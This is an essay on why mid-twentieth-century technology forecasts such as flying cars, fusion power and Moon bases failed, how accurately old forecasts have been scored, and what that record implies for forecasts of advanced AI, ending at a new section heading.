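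Asterisk attributes the slowdown to less productive companies gaining market share from more productive ones. Another explanation, from *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), is that new products in American manufacturing made rivals' products obsolete faster between 1976 and 2018, even as the returns to research rose sharply.

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of new ideas because American courts became more favorable to patent holders in the 1980s, which gave companies more reason to file. If the market explanation is right, many of the missing machines should exist as working prototypes that never found enough buyers. Jet packs and flying cars fit this pattern well, but fusion power stations do not, because nobody has built one yet.

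### Did the easy gains run out?

Gordon attributes the fast growth before 1970 to a group of "Great Inventions" of the late nineteenth century, led by electricity and the internal combustion engine. These brought changes that can happen only once, such as giving a house running water and electric light. Computers produced a second, shorter burst of growth between 1995 and 2004, and he expects future changes to be gradual. The economist Tyler Cowen also thinks that America has used up its "low-hanging fruit", but *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* notes that Cowen expects the country to recover eventually, while Gordon regards slow growth as the natural state.

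On this account, progress should be slowest in the areas the Great Inventions had already transformed. Gordon's essay in Prospect's *The End of Economic Growth* lists food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions as fields where it has slowed since 1970. Transport fits best, because replacing horses with cars changed where people could live and work much more than replacing cars with flying cars would.

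The low-hanging-fruit explanation is weak because nobody can tell in advance which kinds of invention have run out. A LessWrong summary of Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* compares the book to a murder mystery in which the murderer is never caught, because it documents the slowdown without explaining why no comparable inventions followed. Fusion also fits the explanation poorly. Cheap fusion power would be a new Great Invention, and it is late because of difficult physics and too little funding.

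### Regulation and a change of culture

Hall and the investor Peter Thiel think that society chose to slow down. Thiel's firm summed up the complaint in 2011 as "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a reference to Twitter's length limit at the time. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) quotes an essayist who wrote that the Western democracies stopped going to the Moon, gave up supersonic passenger flight and stopped building nuclear plants. The essayist could think of only one parallel, Ming China's abandonment of its treasure fleet. The economist Robin Hanson agrees with Hall in Overcoming Bias' *Elois Ate Your Flying Car*, and says engineers have told him much the same throughout his life.

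If they are right, technology should have stalled where governments regulate heavily and advanced where they do not. Software, which is lightly regulated, has advanced more than aircraft, which fits this pattern. Nuclear fission fits too, because France kept building reactors after American orders had largely stopped, and it now gets about two thirds of its electricity from them. Hall adds that the science-fiction writers' predictions were roughly right except about transport and space travel, which need a lot of energy.

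But machines that use a lot of energy are expensive and dangerous even without regulation, so Hall's pattern would appear even if culture had not changed. Regulation does not explain why the Moon landings ended, which happened because Congress stopped paying for them. Nor does it explain why no second supersonic airliner flew ocean routes, where supersonic flight was always legal. Productivity statistics also omit some of the benefits of regulation. American road deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than 70 per cent since 1970, and the air in most cities is much cleaner.

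### Research under managers

The anthropologist David Graeber, in *Of Flying Cars and the Declining Rate of Profit* (2012), blamed the slowdown on the people who pay for research. He argued that once the Soviet Union no longer seemed a serious rival in space, American governments and companies moved money from rockets and robot factories to technologies for supervising workers and fighting wars. He wrote that about 95 per cent of American robotics funding came through the Pentagon. He also argued that universities had copied the habits of large corporations, so that scientists spent their time writing proposals for rivals to judge and had to say beforehand what they were going to discover.

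This explanation predicts good progress in surveillance, weapons and office software, and little in household robots or space settlement. It fits the lack of household robots and the end of Apollo. As Graeber admitted, it fits military research less well, because decades of generous funding had not produced the ray guns and fighting robots that people expected. He also complained that nobody could have an interesting conversation with a computer. People now do this every day, with technology that came largely from the corporate laboratories he distrusted.

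Graeber went further and wrongly claimed that the grant system "pretty much answers the question" of why there are no teleportation devices or antigravity shoes. Antigravity research had the kind of patrons he wanted in Roger Babson and Agnew Bahnson, but a gravity screen would need negative as well as positive mass, and their money could not produce negative mass.

### Curves that level off

A simpler explanation is that each technology improves quickly until it nears a limit. The usual model is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate is r(1 − P/L), where P is current performance, L is the limit and r is the initial growth rate. Performance still grows at 90% of the initial rate when it reaches 10% of the limit, so the early curve looks exponential, but the rate falls to 10% of its initial value by the time performance reaches 90% of the limit. Forecasters who see only the early part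 of the curve cannot work out the limit from it and have to use physics or economics instead.

The record for human speed, for example, rose by Graeber's figures from 100 miles an hour in 1900 to about 25,000 in 1969, when Apollo 10 returned from the Moon. It doubled every 8.7 years on average, and at that pace people would reach the speed of light before 2100. But 25,000 miles an hour is roughly the speed at which anything falls to Earth from the distance of the Moon. The crew of Artemis II returned at about the same speed in 2026, and going much faster would require a more distant destination and far more fuel.

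| Measure | About 1970 | 2026 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of heat the best fuel-burning power stations turn into electricity | 40% | 64% | About 85%, for gas at 1,600 °C |
| Cruising speed of ordinary airliners | 900 km/h | 900 km/h | About 1,060 km/h, the speed of sound at that height |
| Transistors on one processor | 2,300 | More than 100 billion | The size of atoms, not yet reached |

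The limit can also be economic. Concorde flew faster than sound, but the extra drag made each seat too expensive for most travellers. Levelling off describes airliners, jet packs and chemical rockets, whose performance had come close to what their fuels and engines allow, but not fusion, where reactors are still well short of what physics permits.

It also doesn't explain a slowdown across the whole economy, since new technologies can take over when old ones stop improving, as jets took over from propellers. Bloom and colleagues considered this possibility. If new fields had replaced old ones fast enough, economy-wide research productivity would have held steady, but it fell. Their answer is convincing if progress is measured as percentage growth, though the dispute over patents leaves open whether there were too few inventions or too few ways to profit from them.

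### Electronics and the demand for travel

Kay thought that electronics, an unusual industry, had misled everyone about the rest. He found that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 list of likely innovations was good on electronics. It included fax machines, instant banking and perhaps even pocket telephones, though not the personal computer. Little else on the list had happened. Nobody lit cities with artificial moons or took holidays in undersea colonies, and most electricity still came from burning fossil fuels. Kay concluded that anyone in 1966 who extended the trends in materials, transport and medicines would have expected too much, and that people who judged progress by their computers were making a similar mistake.

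Physics helps explain the difference. Smaller transistors are cheaper and use less energy, and for decades they were also faster. Aircraft designers cannot get similar gains from shrinking aircraft, which must be large enough to carry people. The objection to Kay is that electronics has spread to other sectors. It now runs car engines, guides reusable rockets and keeps many-rotored aircraft stable, so advances in electronics can eventually improve the machines that disappointed him.

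A related argument is that people replaced travel with communication. A video call can take the place of a business trip and costs almost nothing. This would explain weak demand for supersonic flights, whose best customers were business travellers, and video meetings did replace many business trips after 2020. But air travel as a whole grew. Airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and more than four billion in 2019, a roughly sevenfold increase in flights per person. Most travellers wanted cheaper flights more than faster ones. The argument also doesn't explain the absence of fusion power, since better communication doesn't replace the need for electricity.

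### Signs of a recovery

Recent American figures, which mostly measure labour productivity, or output per hour of work, are better. Labour productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s, half the rate of the boom from 1995 to 2004, according to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026). The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that it grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. He said that earlier investment in AI was beginning to pay off, but that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a 2.1 per cent rise over the year to the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, but only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter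 of 2026* (2026).

Kay's pattern seems to be continuing. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity has grown much faster in the information sector than in the economy overall. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think that the general improvement mostly began before generative AI. They think AI's effect on total productivity still appears small because most companies use it lightly or not at all. Output per hour can also rise because companies buy more equipment, and they have been spending heavily on data centres. The faster growth in the 2025 and 2026 figures therefore does not yet show that invention has sped up.

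According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson has a bet with Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8 per cent a year through the 2020s. In February 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office added gains from AI to its baseline forecast for the first time. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* describes the change as premature.

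A lasting recovery would probably require research to become more productive. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find suggestive evidence that generative AI is a new method of invention as well as a technology with many uses. Carollo and colleagues also think it is already speeding up research, and cite OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The economy-wide data on research are too old to show such an effect, and a mathematical result about fluids will raise output only if it leads to a better aircraft or pump. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but even they suggest, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), that economic growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

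## How accurate were the old forecasts, and what went wrong in the bad ones?

Researchers who check old technology forecasts usually find that between a third and a half came true roughly on time. This share, the hit rate, depends heavily on who checks. Published hit rates for the American inventor Ray Kurzweil run from about 3 to 86 per cent. Careful studies are also rare. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) knew of perhaps two with data on forecasts made more than 25 years ahead.

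### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

One of those two studies examines a list in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The book was written over five years at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded after working on nuclear strategy at RAND. The list contains 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" in the last third of the 20th century.

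In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of eight experts judged about 45 per cent of the items on the list accurate. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the method. Each judge independently scored every item from 1 to 5: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for "just wrong", and 5 if the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. An item counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

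Under this strict rule, an item could fail even when most of the panel thought it had happened. If six judges gave an item a 2 and two gave it a 3, the average was 2.25 and the item failed. The judges also differed greatly over how many items had come true, and vague wording made this worse. They largely agreed about satellite broadcasts to homes, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

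| Four best-rated items | Four worst-rated items |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

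None of the four worst items contradicts known physics. Some mammals hibernate, for example, and the United States carried out 27 nuclear tests between 1961 and 1973 to develop explosives for digging and mining. Cost and fear of fallout ended the programme.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those about computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50 per cent. John Kay had formed a similar impression of the list a few years earlier.

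Whether 45 per cent is a bad result depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the items would come true, they were badly overconfident. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of a general-knowledge answer are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

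Muehlhauser doubted this reading, because many of the items are so radical and specific. Perhaps Kahn and Wiener meant only that 90 to 95 of the items each had a "great likelihood" of success, which could mean anything from 65 to 90 per cent. They would then have expected very roughly 60 to 85 successes, which is still too many.

He leaned towards the harsher reading because of the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the second, each main item must have had a probability above 83 per cent. But the second list could have been less likely overall even if the probabilities of some items on the two lists overlapped. The book's introduction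 also says that the book does not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading, but nobody can say by how much.

### A check of sixteen reports

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) to find out how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports, including *The Year 2000* and the RAND study of 1964, and could check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1967 for the year 2000 could be about ten years early or late and still count.

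By this standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded. Kahn and Wiener got 12 of 32 right and the RAND panels 11 of 61. Forecasts about technology did about as well as the rest, at 37 per cent, and those about the economy did worst, at 18 per cent.

Forecasters who extended numerical trends were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for panels of experts. This gap may reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the quality of the methods, because the two groups were forecasting different things. All but one of the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, while the numerical trends came from three reports, on city populations, farming and space technology.

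Mullins tested whether the forecasters had done better than chance. She compared them with a guesser who picks a random date up to 36 years ahead for an event that happens at a random time within 59 years, and who would be right 21 per cent of the time. She concluded that every method beat this figure, but her statistical test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, and she counted a method as better whenever the test failed to show that. The expert panels scored slightly below 21 per cent. Trends, models and scenarios clearly beat it, but the baseline is doubtful because it assumes that every event eventually happens. Muehlhauser, whose organisation had paid for the study, wrote in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he did not find it convincing.

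The study also found that forecasters were as likely to be too pessimistic about dates as too optimistic. But this comparison covers only the 236 of 423 forecasts that had come true, because the others have no actual date to compare with the predicted one. It would therefore leave out the Moon base and fusion power that the RAND panels expected in the 1980s.

It is also unclear how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. Kott and Perconti report that an earlier study by Fye and colleagues found a hit rate of 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14 per cent for longer ones. Mullins found similar hit rates for forecasts of up to ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. But her rule favours longer forecasts, because it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one.

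Some forecasts were so vague that the team had to guess what they meant. The RAND study predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but American troops had carried the bazooka since 1942. It also predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the internet met that description in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

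### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted to test people who had thought seriously about technology but were not famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction, and in 2022 had a small company, Arb Research, score the predictions in their non-fiction. Arb collected about a third of this non-fiction and searched it for predictions. Most had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no existing trend to base it on. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead and counts those rated 4 or 5 as difficult.

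| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

The hit rates leave out the ambiguous cases. If these all counted as misses, the overall rates would fall to 35, 40 and 28 per cent.

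In 1964 Asimov predicted that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote that year that within perhaps fifty years a person could do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. In 1949, though, he had expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. By then the only spacecraft that had worked on the surface for any length of time were NASA's two Viking landers, which could not move.

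Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe denials, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of the two had to be right. A denial deserves more credit if informed people at the time expected the opposite. Few people in 1950 expected a time machine by 2000, but the RAND panel of 1964 gave a date for gravity control, so a forecaster who had ruled it out would have deserved some credit.

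The scores depend on interpretation too. Heinlein predicted that a giant radar net with an "electronic brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first marked this as right, citing autopilots and a military command aircraft, but agreed to change it to ambiguous after a reader objected. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer later used AI language models to find and score the predictions in one article by Asimov. The models gave the same score as Arb to 7 of the 10 predictions that both had identified.

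Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record was "fine", with Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor. He admitted that there was no clear benchmark and that he had simply read the predictions and judged how hard they seemed. He also distinguished overconfident forecasters from those with nothing useful to offer. Kahn and Wiener, for example, got nearly half of an ambitious list right, and he thought their main mistake was presenting it with so much confidence.

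### Kurzweil's record and Luu's stricter marking

Dan Luu, who writes about software and computer hardware, came to a much harsher conclusion. Luu took the futurists on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and marked their predictions exactly as written, counting near misses as wrong. Patrick Dixon scored 10 per cent, Kurzweil 7 per cent and Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Most of the others couldn't be scored because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

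Kurzweil's figure of 86 per cent comes from a count that his business partner Peter Diamandis publicised. It lists 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found that 4 of the 59 predictions clear enough to judge were right. Most of these were unexciting, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants for deaf people.

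A third estimate, between the other two, comes from Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher. He split Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers rated. Slashdot, a technology news site, reports that 12 per cent of the ratings were "true", 12 per cent "weakly true", 10 per cent "cannot decide", 15 per cent "weakly false" and 52 per cent "false". An earlier exercise on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had produced a roughly even split. For 2019, the volunteers unanimously rejected several predictions about virtual reality, including telephone calls with three-dimensional images projected through glasses. Their highest-rated statement was that society would still have an underclass. Armstrong told them, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a full success.

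Luu objects that these percentages pool all the votes, even though some volunteers skipped statements. When Luu averaged the votes on each statement instead, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true" and 32 to "false". But disagreement between voters pulls an average towards the middle, so this method produces fewer clear failures as well as fewer clear successes.

Luu also accuses Karnofsky of scoring too generously. Arb had marked as right some passages that only asked questions about the future or said that something "may well" happen, and Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses. These are fair criticisms of the exact figures. Even after correcting for near misses, Luu finds that the three novelists did much better than the futurists on the Wikipedia list. The remaining disagreement is largely about the purpose of scoring. Someone who has to act on a particular forecast by a particular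 date needs Luu's strict marking, while Karnofsky was asking whether thoughtful people can predict anything at all about the world several decades ahead.

Luu thinks these futurists scored low because they applied one or two big ideas to every subject, understood the subjects only superficially, treated new technology as a cure for everything, and never reviewed their own failures. For comparison, Luu looked at people with detailed knowledge of their field. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions made in 2004, and Microsoft executives wrote memos in the 1990s that accurately predicted how important the web would become. But Luu admits choosing these people from memory because they had done well, and most of Yegge's predictions covered only the next five to ten years. The comparison suggests that expertise helps, but it cannot show how much.

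A forecaster can have a perfect record without being able to see far ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mainly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. His record shows good judgement about other people's claims, but that skill would not have enabled him to predict the smartphone.

### Stine's speed curve

In 1961 the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine argued that science-fiction writers were too cautious. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, he plotted the top speed of human travel against time. A runner in 30,000 BC could reach 10 miles an hour, and a rider in 2000 BC about 30. Trains reached 128 miles an hour in 1905. Aircraft reached 500 in the late 1930s and about 1,300, twice the speed of sound, in 1952. People were due to reach orbital speed, about 17,500 miles an hour, in 1961.

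By Stine's figures, speed doubled about every 14 years between 1905 and 1952, and about every two and a half years after that. A speed that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, but it can if each doubling takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings that take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5 and so on fit into 20 years. Stine read his curve as rising vertically by 1982, when crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds", and he worried that this might be too conservative.

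The simplest formula with this property is v = A/(T − t)ⁿ, where v is the speed, t is the year, T is the year in which the curve becomes vertical, and A and n are positive constants chosen to fit the data. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a formula to about two thousand years of population estimates, with n close to 1. It matched the past well, but it implied that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within ten years, and about 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted date.

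Stine's curve fitted the past because he always plotted the fastest vehicle of the day. He noticed that each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off at its practical limit, but that a new kind had always taken over. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, objects that the line joined four or five unrelated histories. A line through successive speed records also can never go down, whatever happens to individual machines.

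The curve had one success. Members of a US Air Force research office drew it up in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, which is when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. But engineers in 1953 already knew how to reach that speed. German V-2 rockets had flown at about 3,500 miles an hour during the war, and governments were willing to pay for larger missiles. Stine had no machine in mind that could go much faster than a rocket, and no buyer for one. He admitted that he had "no idea" how people would reach near-infinite speed, and took the curve as evidence that somebody would soon make the necessary breakthrough.

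Einstein had published the light limit 56 years earlier. At 99.99 per cent of light speed, a 100-tonne ship would have the kinetic energy of about 150 million megatons of TNT (Broderick gives 220 million). Stine's second curve, for energy, implied that by 1981 one person would control as much power as the whole Sun produces, about 19 trillion times what all of humanity uses today. He warned other writers against extending a single trend while everything else stood still, but his remedy was to extend all the trends at once.

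Stine's confidence is easier to understand given the previous four years. Soon after Sputnik, he had expected the first person to reach orbit in 1967, but Yuri Gagarin got there in April 1961. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine had used a pool of scientific opinion to put the first trip to the Moon in the 1990s. Two years later it changed this to between 1967 and 1969, which was right. Forecasters of space travel had been too cautious, and Stine assumed they always would be.

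The speed record for people has hardly moved since Apollo 10 set it in 1969. The uncrewed Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 miles an hour in 2024 by falling towards the Sun, but that is still less than a thousandth of the speed of light. Broderick notes that Stine left his most extreme curves out of a 1986 sequel.

### Why chip density kept rising

Some trends do last for decades, such as the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Chips had more room to improve, but that does not fully explain why their trend lasted and Stine's curve did not, because both trends began far from their physical limits. In 1971 the smallest features on a chip were about 40,000 times as wide as the gap between neighbouring silicon atoms, and in 1969 the speed of light was about 27,000 times the human speed record.

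However, shrinking a transistor made it cheaper, whereas doubling a ship's speed quadruples its kinetic energy and, if the ship is a rocket, squares the ratio of starting mass to final mass. A rocket that needs 15 tonnes at launch for each tonne it delivers would need 225 tonnes to go twice as fast. Better chips also attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next generation, while few people needed to travel faster than an Apollo crew. Chip companies also used the trend as a timetable, and Luu recalls them racing to beat an industry roadmap based on it.

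Albright asked whether this steady improvement had made computing easier to forecast than other fields. That would explain the 80 per cent score, but results for one field in one book are not enough to establish it.

Some forecasters relied on a sound trend but went wrong when they applied it to something else. From about 2005, smaller transistors could no longer run much faster without overheating, so processor speeds levelled off while the number of transistors kept growing. Luu says that undergraduate classes were already teaching that this would happen when Kurzweil was predicting ever faster growth in computer performance. Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to become cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

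Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to medicine. He wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual rate at the time was 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Stine had drawn a similar curve forty years earlier and concluded that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

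### Lessons for forecasters

The best-supported lesson is to check every trend against known limits. Where the limit is a law of physics, this advice does not depend on small samples or disputed scores, and following it would have been enough to reject Stine's forecast in 1961. Its main weakness is that it would rule out few bad forecasts. None of the four worst items on Kahn and Wiener's list broke a physical law, and cost stopped airliners from getting faster long before they reached a physical limit.

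Asking who would pay for a technology would have caught more of the bad forecasts. A 2009 essay in Locus, a science-fiction magazine, calls the usual mistake the "fallacy of universal wealth". Engineers could already build a domed city with moving pavements, but voters would not accept the taxes needed to pay for it. Concorde, the Apollo programme and nuclear excavation support this lesson. But people chose these examples after they knew the outcome, and none of the studies that scored old forecasts tested whether forecasts of technologies with an obvious buyer were more accurate. Costs are also hard to predict. The same essay said that huge solar power plants did not make much sense, but they have since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity.

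Mullins's data give some support for separating "possible" from "soon". Of the 271 failed forecasts in her main analysis, 84 (nearly a third) were about events that did happen, but earlier or later than her margin of error allowed. A different margin would change that share. The Locus essay suggests one source of such timing errors. Regular commercial flights began about forty years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and writers assumed that space travel would develop at the same pace, although it is much harder and more dangerous.

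A good reason to state probabilities is that they show later readers how confident the forecaster was. Muehlhauser had to infer Kahn and Wiener's confidence from a few ambiguous sentences, when a percentage beside each item would have made it clear. We don't know whether stating probabilities also makes long-range forecasts more accurate. The best evidence on forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose large tournament dealt mostly with questions one to six months ahead. Luu adds that attaching a number to a guess does not improve the guess.

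Luu considers reviewing past errors one of the clearest differences between good and bad forecasters, but the evidence is a handful of people whom Luu chose for their success. Such reviews take little effort, but few forecasters have done them. In 2019 Muehlhauser knew of no high-profile long-range study whose authors or funders had gone back to check it, and RAND published its retrospective on its 1964 forecasts only in 2020. Someone who makes only thirty-year forecasts will see the results once or twice in a career. The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoided this problem by spreading the dates of his predictions over 32 years. He published them on 1 January 2018, covering self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He first marked them a year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks 2019), and planned to do so every year.

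## What do the failed promises say about forecasts of advanced AI?

The forecasters who predicted gravity control and Moon bases also predicted thinking machines. In 1964 Gordon and Helmer asked their automation panel when to expect robot household servants, computers that acquired motives through education, and a machine with an IQ above 150. One questionnaire included the possibility that computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, but that item did not reach the final chart. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years, but in 1985 machines could not reliably follow ordinary speech.

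Sceptics conclude that forecasts of advanced AI deserve the same doubt as the other promises, even if no one can find a flaw in the case for AI. People who expected a Moon base by 1984 could also point to expert opinion and rapid recent progress, and few of them foresaw that the money would run out. Sceptics reason that if experts with good arguments were so often wrong about earlier technologies, good arguments are weak evidence that the AI forecasts are right.

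Several writers have compared AI with one of the missing technologies. Robert Heinlein's 1949 list included both manlike robots and faster-than-light travel. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 paper for RAND, and said that the first man to climb a tree could also have claimed progress towards the Moon. In 2014 the software developer Maciej Cegłowski pointed out that aircraft speeds had risen rapidly for decades and then stopped rising, and suggested that computers were reaching the same point. A year later Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

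### Cowen's challenge and Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. The economist Tyler Cowen responded by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and warned against looking only at those famous for being right. If the record is poor, people might do better to ignore such theories and work on present problems.

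This challenge led Karnofsky to commission the scoring of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. He concluded that even a mediocre record is good enough to justify attention. Suppose today's AI forecasts are either as good as Asimov's difficult predictions, 48 per cent of which came true, or as bad as Heinlein's, at 6 per cent. Someone who thought both equally likely would give an AI forecast about a 27 per cent chance of coming true, which is far higher than the chance of the house fires people insure against.

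He also expects AI forecasts to do better than the novelists' did, because the novelists guessed casually, while AI forecasters weigh opposing arguments and state their uncertainty. This argument is weaker, because the RAND panels were also careful and most of their checkable forecasts failed.

A bigger problem is that the same calculation would have given gravity control a 27 per cent chance. An average over hundreds of predictions does not distinguish those that physics allows from those it rules out. Most of the predictions were also far less dramatic than a machine that transforms the whole economy. The record is evidence against the claim that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future, but any estimate of the probability of advanced AI has to be based on evidence about AI.

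### The brain as an existence proof

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and does almost everything that forecasters wanted from a thinking machine, so no law of physics can forbid human-level intelligence. No comparable example exists for gravity control or for faster-than-light travel, since no known object or signal overtakes light.

The fact that brains can think does not quite prove that computers can. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can reproduce. If he is right, fully humanlike AI would need a different kind of machine. But no experiment has found such a process in the brain, and if the brain follows the known laws of everyday matter, a large enough computer could in principle simulate it. Computers have also begun to prove some abilities directly,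 as when a program solves a famous mathematical problem.

The brain is proof that human-level intelligence is possible, but we can't use it to predict when a machine might match it or what that machine would cost to build and run. The brain was just as good an existence proof in 1964 as it is now, and birds had been flying for more than a hundred million years before the Wright brothers did.

It also provides little evidence of how far machines could surpass people. There are reasons to doubt that the brain is near the maximum possible intelligence. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second at most, while signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 million metres a second. A computer can also be larger than a brain, and its owner can copy a trained program in minutes. These advantages make it likely that machines can outthink people, but they do not show how much more a superior intelligence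 could achieve, because some problems require experiments or materials more than thought.

### The machine with an IQ above 150

The RAND panel put the machine's arrival at 1990. This forecast is a useful test because Gordon and Helmer defined it carefully. The machine had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, and nobody had to decide whether it really understood them. Most of the panel thought this would take at least 20 years. A minority expected it sooner because they thought researchers would by then have solved the general problem of recognising patterns.

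Language models reached that level in 2026. The website Tracking AI gives them two sets of IQ questions, a public one in the style of the high-IQ society Mensa and an unpublished one whose answers cannot be in their training data. By July, models had scored above 140 on the public set, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026). On the unpublished set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136, making it the first model to pass 130 (ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高*, 2026). In September, 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026) reported that an AI had scored the maximum of 151 on a Mensa test. About one person in 3,000 would score that high.

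The panel expected the machine to take 26 years and it took about 62, so the forecast date was far off. But the machine was eventually built, while gravity control, for which the same study also forecast a date, is no closer than it was in 1964.

A high IQ score means less for a model than for a person, because psychologists designed IQ tests for people, whose scores correlate with many other abilities. ETtoday notes that the score reveals little about a model's factual accuracy or ability to carry out long tasks. Memorised answers are a smaller worry than before, because models now also do well on puzzles that are new to them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on a private set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24 to 91 per cent in a year. A harder test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a program in an interactive environment without giving it the rules or the goal. The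 competition's winner scored 73 per cent on this test, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a special set-up.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

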